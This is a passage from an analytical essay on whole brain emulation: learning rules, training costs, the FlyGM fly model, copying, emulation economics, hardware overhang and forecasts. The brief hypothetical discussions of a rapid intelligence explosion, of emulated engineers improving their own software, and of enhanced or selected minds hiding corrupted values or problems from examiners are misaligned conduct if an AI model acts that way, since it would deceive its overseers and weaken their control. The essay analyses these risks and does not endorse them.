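*A* and *B* set the size of the changes, and *T* is typically about 20 milliseconds. The synapse strengthens if its signal might have helped to cause the spike, and weakens if the signal came too late. A computer can apply this rule easily, but in real synapses, dopamine and activity at neighbouring synapses can also alter the result. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which strengthening one synapse made others within 10 micrometres easier to strengthen for about ten minutes.

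Changes over days depend on more chemistry. Cells switch genes on, make new proteins and build or dismantle synapses, and sleep affects how well memories last. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation could probably leave out the growth of new neurons if it only had to work for a few days. But they consider the remodelling of dendrites and synapses important to learning, and modelling it would mean representing how cells grow and push against one another.

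Drugs can easily disrupt learning while other abilities keep working. Someone who has taken a strong sedative can sometimes talk and follow instructions but remember nothing of it the next day. An emulation whose simulated brain chemistry is slightly wrong might similarly pass a short interview but be unable to learn a job.

### Why can't researchers just watch synapses change?

To find the update rules, researchers would ideally follow many synapses in a living brain, along with their molecules and the activity of the two neurons each synapse connects. No existing method can do this. The methods used for wiring maps need dead tissue, so they capture each brain at only one moment. Microscopes for living animals can follow individual synapses near the brain's surface for months, and studies using them have found that most synapses remain stable for that long. But these microscopes cannot measure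 most of the molecules involved.

Recordings of activity are also too short. Zanichelli and colleagues found that, in every animal they surveyed, the longest recordings covered less than 1% of the animal's lifespan. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemicals that modify brain activity.

Researchers can instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways and preserve them at chosen times. This gives much better control, but each preserved neuron shows only one end point, and cells in a dish may not learn as they would in a brain. People may share most of their update rules, since the rules depend on types of cell and molecule. If so, scientists would have to work them out only once and could use them in every human emulation.

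Small errors that always push in the same direction add up, and a short test might miss them. Suppose a model makes a group of synapses 0.1% stronger than it should on each simulated day. After a week they are only 0.7% too strong, but after 20 years they are almost 1,500 times as strong as they should be. Real brains have processes that pull synapses back into a normal range, which would prevent anything so extreme, but the model would have to get those processes right too. A long education therefore requires much more accurate learning rules than a short test does.

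### Teaching it as one teaches a person

The simplest proposal is to give the emulation lessons, practice and feedback, and rely on its plasticity to learn from them. This needs no theory of intelligence, and billions of people show that human brains can learn this way. Nobody has shown such learning in an emulation of any animal's whole brain.

Suppose a generic emulation had lost its original's learned knowledge and needed 20 years of upbringing. The table shows how long that would take and what it would cost, using the speeds and rental costs worked out earlier.

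| Speed | Time on the clock | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1/120 of natural speed | 2,400 years | not worth pricing |
| Half natural speed, 62,500 chips | 40 years | $44 billion |
| Natural speed, 40,000 chips | 20 years | $14 billion |
| 5 times, 20,000 chips | 4 years | $1.4 billion |
| 7 times, 40,000 chips | 2 years and 10 months | $2 billion |
| 1,000 times | about a week | no such machine exists |

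The $1.4 billion figure assumes $40,000 an hour for 20,000 chips, which are too few for an emulation that can learn. Using 40,000 chips would double the cost to $2.8 billion. The speeds of five and seven times natural speed are also best cases. If memory prices followed the 2008 trend for ten years, the upbringing at seven times natural speed would cost about $17 million.

A good scan of an educated adult would avoid most of this expense. Five years of training for a second profession would take less than nine months at seven times natural speed and cost about $500 million. The owners would have to pay for that training only once, because they could save the trained emulation.

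Teaching could take an emulation somewhat beyond any one person. It would not age, so it could study for a century in its prime and combine the knowledge of a surgeon, a physicist and a lawyer. It could also have better tools. Chalmers suggests that people might exceed the abilities of an unaided brain by working in an increasingly sophisticated environment, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that a simulated brain could have computer interfaces without the risks of surgery. But the emulation would still have a human brain, and extra years of practice usually bring smaller and smaller gains. There is no evidence that they would open a gap like the one between people and chimpanzees.

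The brain might also fill up, although a rough calculation suggests that other limits would come first. Sandberg and Bostrom list a 1986 estimate by Thomas Landauer that people store about two bits a second while awake, and they report theoretical support for a capacity of around one bit per synapse. At that rate, a brain with 170 trillion synapses that was awake 16 hours a day would take about four million years to fill. Landauer's figure may leave out a lot of what people learn, and old and new memories could interfere much sooner. Linssen and Lemmens mention that human brains may be unsuited to lives of thousands of years for this reason.

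The main dangers of teaching an emulation are those of a bad upbringing, made worse by isolation. An emulation with dull surroundings, no friends and no choice about its work might become depressed or stop cooperating. If it ran at high speed, it could experience years of suffering before anyone outside noticed.

### Adjusting its connections by machine learning

Engineers could train the emulation with a program that gives it tasks, scores the results and adjusts its synapses to improve the score, rather than rely on its own plasticity. This could work even if the brain's learning rules remained unknown. The emulation might also exceed human ability, because it would not have to learn the way a person does.

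The usual method for training neural networks would be hard to use at this scale. It keeps a record of the network's activity so that it can trace each error back to the connections that contributed to it. For the five-compartment model described earlier, storing one four-byte voltage per compartment at every step would take

4.3 × 10¹¹ compartments × 4 bytes × 10,000 steps ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bytes

for each second of brain time. That is 17 petabytes, about three times El Capitan's fast memory, and a useful task might last for minutes. Engineers can save memory by recalculating some of the activity, but this takes more computing. Reinforcement learning can also work from the score alone, but with so many connections it could need an enormous number of attempts.

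The closest experiment so far used a fruit fly. Jin, Zhu and colleagues built a controller called FlyGM around the fly's wiring map and trained it to move a simulated body (*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, 2026).

1. A trained encoder compresses 1,253 measurements of the body's position, movement, touch and vision, and passes the result to the sensory neurons.
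2. The program adds up the signals reaching each neuron, using the number of synapses as the strength of each connection and the neurotransmitter to decide its sign.
3. A small trained network, shared by all the neurons, combines this sum with a trained description of the particular neuron and produces its new state, which is a list of 32 numbers.
4. A trained decoder reads the brain's output neurons and sets 59 controls for the legs, head, abdomen and sticky feet.

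Jin and colleagues first trained FlyGM to imitate an existing controller, an ordinary neural network that had learned from the movements of real flies. They then improved it with reinforcement learning. FlyGM could start walking, keep a straight course and turn. Another version flew, with a separate program supplying the basic wingbeat.

They gave the same training to networks with other wiring, the kind of comparison the digital sphinx lacked. The table shows the average error in the fly's direction, in degrees, on the easiest course and the sharpest turn they compared.

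| Network | Straight, at 2 cm a second | Sharpest turn, at 3 cm a second |
|---|---|---|
| Real fly wiring | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Shuffled wiring, with the same number of connections per neuron | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Random wiring | 12.1 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary network with no wiring map | 6.8 | 13.9 |

The network with the real wiring also learned faster from the existing controller. The shuffled and random networks treated all connections as equally strong, which might have put them at a disadvantage, but FlyGM still beat them when Jin and colleagues removed its connection strengths too. This is fairly good evidence that something about the fly's wiring makes it easier to train a network to walk.

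The connections in the copied fly brain never changed. All the learning took place in the encoder, the decoder and the artificial rules for updating neurons, so this result is not evidence that a copied fly brain can learn. A living fly learns largely by changing its connections. The map also covers only the brain, so the decoder had to do the work of the nerve cord.

Training can make up for doubtful biology. In FlyGM, Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as an excitatory neurotransmitter, an assumption that had spoiled the response to bitter tastes in the model by Shiu and colleagues. FlyGM still learned to walk and fly, so good performance after training doesn't show that the untrained parts match the animal.

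The virtual rodent, described by Aldarondo and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024, is even further from an emulation because it had no wiring map. They used reinforcement learning to train an artificial neural network to move a simulated rat body the way real rats move. In two brain areas involved in movement, the network's activity predicted the rats' recorded neural activity better than any feature of their movements did. This suggests that a new network can come to work somewhat like a brain if it has to solve the same problem with a similar body. As with FlyGM, the researchers trained a new network rather than a copied brain.

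Training an emulation's own connections could damage it in ways that a task score would not reveal. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, and an emulated person could lose friendships, moral habits or the ability to recognise pain. Training might also produce high scores without real understanding, much as some of Lappalainen and colleagues' visual models performed well with the wrong mechanism. After enough adjustment, the emulation might become a new AI system that no longer emulated a human brain.

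### Altering the brain

Engineers could also change the emulation's structure. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists the ease of editing software among the advantages of digital minds. Researchers could add neurons to an area of the cortex, or make existing ones more or less excitable, and see what happened. Such experiments would be far harder in a living brain.

Adding neurons would take little extra computation. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion, so 10% more would mean 1.6 billion new neurons. With 2,000 synapses each, they would increase the brain's total number of synapses by only about 2%. Knowing where to connect them would be harder. New neurons do join existing circuits in a few regions of adult animals' brains, but an emulation could copy this process only if its models of growth and plasticity were accurate.

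More neurons do not automatically make a brain smarter. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that elephants have 257 billion neurons, about three times as many as people. Most of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, so their location and connections evidently matter. People have much larger brains than chimpanzees, but evolution also rewired the human brain and lengthened childhood.

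Chalmers finds it implausible that evolution has brought human intelligence to a local peak, where every small change would make it worse. A more specific reason for optimism about emulations is that evolution had to build brains that could pass through the birth canal and run on 20 watts. A change that would have starved a person or made birth impossible could still improve an emulation. This suggests that improvements may exist, but gives little help in finding them.

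Most arbitrary changes to an emulation would probably do harm. Too much excitation could cause something like a seizure, and an attempt to improve concentration could produce obsession. Backups would let the researchers start again, but if emulations are conscious, the damaged copy would still have suffered. Bostrom also discusses creating a superintelligence with good motives by enhancing a mind whose motives are already acceptable, and warns that the enhancement could corrupt those motives. Researchers might not notice the corruption if the altered emulation could still describe its old values convincingly.

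### Selecting among varied copies

If nobody knows which changes would help, researchers could make many slightly different copies of an emulation, test them and keep the best. They could then vary that one and repeat. Chalmers points out that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding or foresight, so people should in principle be able to do the same faster.

The expected gain from one round is roughly

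gain = *i* × *r* × *s* − *h*.

Here *s* is how much ability varies among the copies (its standard deviation), *r* is the correlation between test scores and real ability, and *h* is the average harm done by the changes. The factor *i* depends on the number of copies and is about 1.5 for the best of 10, 2.5 for the best of 100 and 3.2 for the best of 1,000. As an invented example, suppose ability varies by 3 IQ points, the correlation is 0.7 and the changes lower ability by 4 points on average. The best of 100 copies would then gain about 1.3 points. Making and testing ten times as many copies would add only another 1.5 points.

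Testing copies would be expensive on current hardware. At seven times natural speed, testing one copy for a subjective month would cost about $8.3 million, so testing 100 would cost more than $800 million. A month might also be too short to reveal slow damage to memory or mood. Much cheaper computers would make selection more practical, and many small gains might eventually add up, but only if later changes did not undo earlier ones.

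Another difference from evolution is that natural selection acts on genes, which guide the growth of the whole brain, while an emulation of an adult is a finished brain with 170 trillion separate synapses. Changing these synapses at random would mostly erase knowledge. Researchers would do better to vary a few general properties, such as the learning rate in one type of cell. Linssen and Lemmens mention the possibility of software that grows a human nervous system from a simulated fertilised egg. Selection could then act on simulated genes, but each candidate would need its own childhood, costing about $2 billion on the earlier figures, and modellers would also have to reproduce human development.

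Selection produces whatever the tests reward. If the tests measured only exam scores and obedience, the winners might be good at pleasing examiners or hiding their problems. The process would also create many minds and discard most of them, which would be a serious moral problem if they were conscious.

### Is emulation an extendible method?

Chalmers doubts that emulation is "extendible", or easy to improve into something smarter. He compares it to ordinary reproduction, which creates human-level intelligence but doesn't produce smarter children just because people get better at it. He thinks machine learning and artificial evolution are extendible, because engineers can improve the algorithm or run it for longer.

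The four proposals would each add an extendible method to an emulation. Teaching is the least promising for reaching superintelligence, because it gives the brain more time to learn but leaves its learning algorithm unchanged. Machine learning, alteration and selection could change the algorithm or the structure that limits it.

However, a method that could train an emulation into a superintelligence might work as well on an artificial network that was cheaper to run and easier to change. The emulation's advantage is that it would start with human abilities, so the training would not have to create them. That advantage matters less the closer other AI systems come to human ability.

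## Would speed and copying bring a rapid jump in capability?

If one human emulation worked, could learn, and was as able as a good engineer, its owners could run it faster or copy it without altering how its mind works. Making it more intelligent would require one of the uncertain methods of enhancement. The gain from speed and copying would depend mainly on how much spare hardware existed when the first emulation worked, and on how much of its work had to wait for physical processes. On the chips of 2026, the first few emulations would add little to the world's research, but if computers became much cheaper before the first success, capability could rise suddenly.

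### Would a faster mind be a cleverer one?

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge separates "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. He imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He allows that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

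A dog's mind would still be a dog's mind if it ran much faster, which is a good reason not to expect speed alone to produce a new kind of intelligence. The example is a weaker argument against large gains from fast human minds, because people already do science, write down what they find and build on it. In the last thousand years they produced calculus, vaccines and computers. A fast emulation could do the same kind of work, including work on the chips and software that run it.

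In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asks whether a human or a dog brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. He points out that a person of normal intelligence with enough scrap paper could act as a universal Turing machine, carrying out by hand any computation a computer can do. In principle, that person could run the program of a superintelligent mind, which no dog could do. But someone would have to write the program first, and a person who normally completes one step a second would complete only a million a second at a millionfold speed-up, far fewer than a phone.

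A fast mind would also wear out sooner in outside time. Vinge guesses that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times natural speed, three weeks is more than 57,000 years of thought. The mind's owners could restart it from an earlier backup, but it would lose whatever it had learned since.

Some writers expect increases in speed to lead to further increases. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and quotes a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which human-level AIs design faster processors and then run on them. If each doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' own time, the first takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and all the rest happen within four years of the start. Chalmers notes that physical limits would eventually stop this.

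An intelligence explosion is a separate process, in which each generation of minds designs a more intelligent one. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this could fail, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total improvement would then never exceed about 21%, however fast the designers worked.

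### Train once, copy many times

Copying is more practical than extreme speed, because extra copies can run on separate groups of chips that rarely have to exchange messages. It also spreads the cost of training. A hospital system that wants a thousand human surgeons has to train a thousand people, but it could train one emulation and copy it. If five years of professional training for the emulation cost $500 million, the training cost across a thousand copies would be $500,000 each.

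Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a way to get more work from the same hardware. The owners save an emulation when it is rested and concentrating well, start a fresh copy from that saved state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Human output varies a lot with tiredness, boredom and distraction, so Shulman thinks the method might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

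In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) calls such short-lived copies "spurs". He expects them to do most of the work in an emulation economy and puts the saving at a factor of two or three. The drawback is that deleting a copy also deletes everything it learned. For longer jobs, Shulman suggests letting one copy learn the background, then saving that copy as the new starting point.

Shulman expects larger gains from experiments in education. An emulation's owners could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, and use the best as the starting point for the next generation. This would need very cheap hardware, since testing even 100 copies for a month of subjective time would cost more than $800 million on 2026 chips.

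Copies might also cooperate unusually well. They would start with the same loyalties, which their owners could check with psychological tests and staged situations. If the owners replaced each copy after a short time, its values would have little time to change. Shulman calls a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims a "superorganism". He argues that such groups could outcompete emulations that care mainly about their own survival.

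Hanson disagrees in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argues that contracts, property rights and trade already provide most of the benefits of cooperation, and that an emulation could agree to the terms of its existence before anyone copied it. He also points out that a group that always returns to one saved mind would innovate less. Copies that adapted to different jobs would each learn something useful, but there may be no way to merge those lessons into a single mind.

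Their dispute is mostly about scale. Hanson accepts that copies of one well-trained worker could coordinate somewhat more easily, but doubts that this would unite a whole civilisation. A research laboratory with a few thousand copies would not need that much unity. His point about innovation matters more for a laboratory, because copies of one engineer would share her blind spots. The laboratory would probably do better with copies of several people, which means paying for several scans.

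Copying also cannot replace time, because some ideas have to come before others. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, says that 10,000 people researching for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working on the same thing for ten. Copies are most useful for work that divides into separate parts, such as checking a large program, while speed is more useful for a long chain of reasoning.

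### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson estimates that an economy run by emulations might double every few weeks. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. One that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after a year.

Hanson says that fast thinking by itself should not raise growth much. His main reason for expecting rapid growth is that factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. A simple economic formula shows why this matters. Let *K* be the amount of machinery and other capital, *L* the number of workers, *A* the level of technology and *Y* total output:

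*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

The exponents are based on a third of income going to the owners of capital. If both the machinery and the number of workers double, output doubles, but if only the machinery doubles, output rises by just 26%, because the extra machines have too few people to run them. Human workers take about 20 years to grow up, but an emulation needs only a computer, so the workforce could grow as fast as the factories that make computers.

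The figure of a few weeks is based on how long factories today take to duplicate their own mass, and on the historical pattern in which farming economies grew faster than foraging ones and industrial economies faster still. Both are weak evidence. Three eras give only two jumps from which to predict the next, and a factory that produces its own weight in goods within weeks has not necessarily produced another factory. Chip factories take years to build, and an economy that needed more of them could not keep doubling much faster than the number of chip factories did.

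Hanson also assumes that emulations are cheap to make, that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that other forms of AI are less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. Governments that limited copying could slow the growth. Shulman thinks such limits would be hard to maintain, because a country that allowed unlimited copying might gain an overwhelming economic and military lead.

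Both writers expect owners to keep copying an emulation until its wage falls close to the cost of running it. But this cannot start until the computer costs no more per hour than a person with the same skills. Before then, emulations make sense only for work that people cannot do or cannot do quickly enough.

### How many emulations could run?

Holding one emulation that can learn takes about 40,000 H100 chips. AI 2027, a 2025 forecast of AI development, suggests a world stock of AI chips equal to about 18 million H100s at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. Those stocks could run about 450, 1,000 and 2,500 emulations respectively.

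| Stock, in H100 equivalents | Emulations on all the chips | Emulations on 1% of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 million | 450 | 4 |
| 40 million | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 million | 2,500 | 25 |

If each emulation needs 37,500 to 62,500 chips, 40 million chips could run between 640 and about 1,070 emulations. These numbers are rough because H100 equivalents usually measure computing speed rather than memory.

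Hanson expects emulations to work about 12 hours of each subjective day. At seven times natural speed, the best case for 40,000 chips, an emulation would work 588 subjective hours per calendar week, nearly 15 times a person's 40-hour week. A thousand emulations would therefore match about 15,000 full-time workers, and would take up every AI chip in the world. Ten would match about 150 workers.

Even at seven times natural speed, each hour an emulation experiences would cost about $11,400 in chip rental. If the emulation spent half its time resting, each working hour would cost about $23,000, more than a hundred times the $200 an hour that a skilled professional might cost. Replacing tired copies with fresh ones could remove the rest time, but the work would still cost 57 times as much as the professional's.

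If memory prices followed the pre-2008 trend, the price of that continuous work would fall to $200 an hour in about eight and a half years. Better software could lower it sooner. If software cut the hardware needed a hundredfold without losing speed, the price would immediately fall to about $114 an hour, and 40 million chips could run 100,000 emulations. In a passage quoted in Carl Shulman's 2008 post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Hanson expected engineers to find the first several orders of magnitude of savings easily and further savings with much more difficulty. The estimate of 40,000 chips already assumes some savings, such as skipping idle synapses, so it may already include part of the improvement Hanson expected.

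### Which technology would come last?

According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom argues that the order in which scanning, translation (turning the scan into a working model) and computing power mature affects how much warning people get and how many copies can run on the first day.

| Last to mature | Before the first emulation | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | People have a good model but can run it only very slowly or in part | One expensive copy, then more as hardware gets cheaper |
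| Scanning | Animal emulations work, and a large human scanning project is visibly under way | Possibly many copies at once, but after years of warning |
| Translation | Human scans and powerful computers exist, but the models fail | Possibly many copies soon after a discovery |

Translation is the most likely of the three to cause a surprise, because finding a missing rule about how synapses change could turn a stored scan from a useless file into a working mind. A comment on the same reading guide compares copying a brain to stealing technology that an advanced civilisation keeps locked up. The thief gains nothing until the lock opens, and then gets everything inside. Evolution has already designed the brain, so people copying it might likewise go from very little ability to a whole human mind.

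There would still likely be some warning, because researchers would probably test the missing rule in animals first. A mouse emulation that learned normally would show that a human emulation might be close. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a later part of the guide, Bostrom thinks even an insect emulation would make the remaining path much clearer.

If computing power is not the last part of the technology to be ready, it can keep improving while the builders finish the rest. This creates a hardware overhang, meaning that there is already enough computing power to run many emulations when the first one works. For example, suppose a project can just afford the hardware for one emulation but needs another 15 years to get its model working. If the cost of running an emulation falls tenfold every five years, the same budget will then run a thousand copies. Salamon (2011) similarly argues that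 if software is the bottleneck for AI, the hardware may be able to run the first human-level AI much faster than human thought.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines the prediction that cheap hardware will soon lead to human-level AI. In his summary, Sandberg notes that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. He suggests that progress depends on rare ideas and on experiments that must be done in sequence.

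Shulman and Sandberg conclude that an early transition would be gradual and a late one sharp. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level system will use about as much computing as its makers can afford, leaving little for copies. If software is the limit, hardware will have passed the necessary level long before, leaving plenty of computing for copies. Sandberg says emulation could also bring a sharp transition if the builders get stuck on the neuroscience. He considers a sudden transition more dangerous because society would have little time to prepare, and suggests that faster work on scanning might make it more gradual.

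One objection, raised in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, is that developers would already have used any spare hardware. The objection is strong for AI systems that become more useful as they grow, because each improvement gives developers a reason to buy more chips. It is weaker for emulation, because an emulation of an engineer that is only half right may do no useful engineering. Nobody would run thousands of copies until the emulation worked.

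As of 2026, computing power seems unlikely to be the last requirement for human emulation to be met. The largest supercomputers might already be able to run a moderately detailed emulation, but nobody has a sufficiently detailed scan of a whole human brain or a reliable model of how brains learn. Some overhang is therefore likely, meaning that more computing power would exist than the first emulation needs, unless capturing finer biological detail takes thousands of times more computing. Even with an overhang, the emulation's owners would have to outbid other buyers for the chips.

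### Waiting for experiments

Faster thinking does not make cells grow or concrete set any faster. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the writer Kevin Kelly objects to predictions of very rapid progress for this reason. He argues that progress will soon depend on slower processes, however fast people think.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let *w* be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for physical experiments, and *N* the speed-up of everything else. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

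1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *N*)

Suppose a two-year project involves one year of thinking and one year of waiting. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take a year, so faster thinking can at most double its pace. If waiting takes up a tenth of the project's time, the limit is a tenfold speedup.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 7 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Unlimited speed |
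|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.75 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| A tenth | 4.4 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| A hundredth | 6.6 times | 91 times | 100 times |

The same arithmetic limits the speed explosion described earlier. Suppose each doubling of processor speed takes one year of thinking and one year of building and testing. The thinking time halves with each new generation of processors, but the building time does not change. Ten doublings would then take about 12 years instead of 20. After the first few, each would take slightly more than a year, so speed would grow steadily at not quite twice the old rate.

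Emulated researchers could ease these limits somewhat by planning their experiments more carefully, running more of them at once, or choosing problems that need few of them. Mathematics, for example, needs almost none. Testing a change to the emulation software also takes less clock time when the test subjects are emulations running as fast as the researchers. But checking whether an emulation still matches a living brain requires a living brain, which runs only at natural speed.

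IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* quotes Sandberg's list of other possible limits, including economic growth, investment, software complexity and hardware supply, and argues that none of them rules out an intelligence explosion. That may be right, but a limit can still make the change take decades instead of months.

### When would a slow transition become a fast one?

According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom calls a transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. He describes the rate of improvement as effort divided by the difficulty of further gains. He expects the difficulty to fall for a while after the first emulation, because engineers could edit software instead of scanning more brains. Owners could also buy more hardware. He expects the easy gains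 to run out eventually.

Shulman's 2008 post describes how a rapid jump might begin. A large emulation project would employ many skilled engineers who understand its software better than anyone else. Once the project could emulate those engineers and run the copies at faster than human speed, the copies could improve the software that runs them and look for new ways to raise money for hardware.

An improvement feeds back more strongly when it helps with more of the work. *Superintelligence 6* uses the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their time searching, the improvement saves them only 0.05% of their time. By contrast, a 10% faster emulation program would speed up everything its emulated engineers did inside the computer, though not the outside suppliers of chips and electricity.

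The next table compares two hypothetical cases. In the slow case, the owners have 1% of a stock of 40 million chips. In the fast case, they have the same budget but a 15-year hardware overhang, and better software has cut the hardware needed per emulation by a factor of 100.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware available, in H100 equivalents | 400,000 | 400 million |
| Hardware needed per emulation | 40,000 | 400 |
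| Number of emulations | 10 | 1 million |
| Share of research time spent waiting | half | a tenth |
| Pace of a research project at 7 times natural speed | 1.75 times | 4.4 times |

The slow case would add one small, very expensive research group. The fast case would add the equivalent of nearly 15 million full-time workers, assuming the copies work as many hours as Hanson expects. Speed is the same in both cases, and most of the difference comes from hardware and software efficiency. In the fast case, the owners would also need enough different kinds of work for a million copies, and governments would have to let them make that many.

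Even the fast case would probably not lead to superintelligence in minutes or days. At seven times natural speed, each emulation does only a week of thinking in a day, and a million copies cannot turn that week into a year of consecutive work. A transition within days would require much higher speeds and improvements that the emulations could find and test almost entirely in software. A transition over months or years is easier to imagine, but only if the emulations could design a better mind, or if their combined work already was collective superintelligence.

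## Would emulation arrive before superintelligence by other means?

Emulation probably would not arrive first. Most forecasts that give a date put the first human emulation after 2060, and most forecasters expect AI to match people at intellectual work before then. An emulation that arrived second would have to compete with AI that already did the same work more cheaply. Supporters of emulation reply that it could still be the safer route, and that a pause in AI development might give it time to catch up.

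### Forecasts for flies, mice and people

Forecasters mean different things by a successful emulation. Maximilian Schons, writing for Asimov Press, expects a well-validated model of a fruit fly or young zebrafish within three to eight years, a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He thinks any viable emulation has to model how activity changes the brain's wiring, a stricter requirement than the "minimal brain emulation" he and his colleagues defined. But he expects the first emulations to be generic. They would combine data from many individuals and would not preserve any individual's personality.

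Schons's dates are loose. He allows another ten years for the mouse and another 20 to 50 for the human, which could push a human emulation into the 2090s. In May 2026, the Allen Institute also estimated three to eight years for the fly and the fish, and a few decades for the human. Its estimate is hardly independent, because the institute was reporting the work of Zanichelli and colleagues, which Schons led and one of the institute's scientists co-wrote.

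The worm may not be the first animal emulated, even though it has the smallest nervous system. Neural activity is so hard to record in crawling worms that the best attempts capture less than a third of their neurons.

Older and broader forecasts for human emulation give later dates. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) estimated the date by repeatedly drawing random values for the uncertain quantities. Its median was 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*. In late 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, was November 2073 for the question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 hardware forecast implied that computing for a detailed emulation would be affordable by about 2049, but emulation also requires a scan and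 a working model.

Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, gives the earliest date for emulating a mouse brain. It plans to do so within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

| Forecast from | What would count as success | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems | A mouse brain with 70 million neurons | about March 2028 |
| Schons | A well-validated fly or young zebrafish | about 2029 to 2034 |
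| Schons | A convincing, generic mouse | 2030s, or ten years later |
| Schons | A generic human | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Sandberg | A scanned human brain, running as a model that matches its functions one to one | median 2064 |
| Metaculus | A human brain emulated "in full" | median 2073, range 2042 to 2207 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey of neuroscientists | A human emulation | median about 2125 |

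Eon's date is not credible if the model has to follow a real mouse's wiring. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* points out that even the best existing maps cover far less than a whole mouse brain. The American government's programme to map the mouse brain will take many years, according to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, and Schons says it aims to scan only about a thirtieth of the brain by 2028. A complete map might cost around $1 billion. Eon's seed round raised $3.5 million, according to Untapped Ventures, one of its investors. Eon could perhaps simulate 70 million neurons with guessed wiring by 2028, but the result would not be a copy of a real mouse's brain.

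Schons's date for a human depends on a method that nobody has shown to work for a whole brain. He calculates that recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. The best optical methods record about a million cells 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the capacity to collect brain data has grown roughly fivefold per decade. At that rate, recording a whole human brain would take another

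log(17.2 × 10¹² ÷ 2 × 10⁷) ÷ log 5 ≈ 8.5 decades,

which is about 2110. A mouse would take about four decades. To finish a human emulation by the late 2040s, researchers would have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and molecules, which they can measure in dead tissue. Schons calls this approach speculative.

### Why is machine learning ahead?

Forecasts for AI also depend on the definition. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median of 2050 from its expert panel, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. Under its demanding definition, the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

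Emulation could narrowly come first if Schons's optimistic date and the panel's slow one were both right. Forecasters think this very unlikely. In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016), 434 people together gave it a 1% chance. The forecast was also 1% on another Metaculus question, by will_aldred (2024), on whether human mind uploading will have happened five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. These are volunteers' opinions about events with no close precedent, so the exact percentage means little, but both forecasts are clearly low.

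AI is ahead of emulation partly because it gets far more money. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that worldwide funding for basic neuroscience has been about $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years, spread over many small grants, though the total depends on what counts as basic neuroscience. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

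AI developers also learn from their mistakes much faster. They can change a training program, test the result and keep what works, and they can sell a model that does only some jobs well. Emulation researchers may wait years for one dataset. Schons describes a project by Harvard, Janelia and Google that began in 2019 and has cost more than $10 million. After hundreds of attempts, the researchers recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in one young zebrafish and then scanned the same fish's brain, but the team was still correcting the wiring map when he wrote.

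The length of task AI systems can complete is growing much faster than brain-recording capacity. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that task length doubles every four to four and a half months. Brain data grows fivefold per decade, which means it doubles about every four years. Because the two rates measure different things, comparing them does not show how far each field is from its goal.

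Finally, machine learning does not need a brain scan. Developers can train a network on text, images and practice tasks without knowing how a brain does the same work, so they do not need most of the measurements whose absence holds emulation back.

### Are the new brain projects trying to build emulations?

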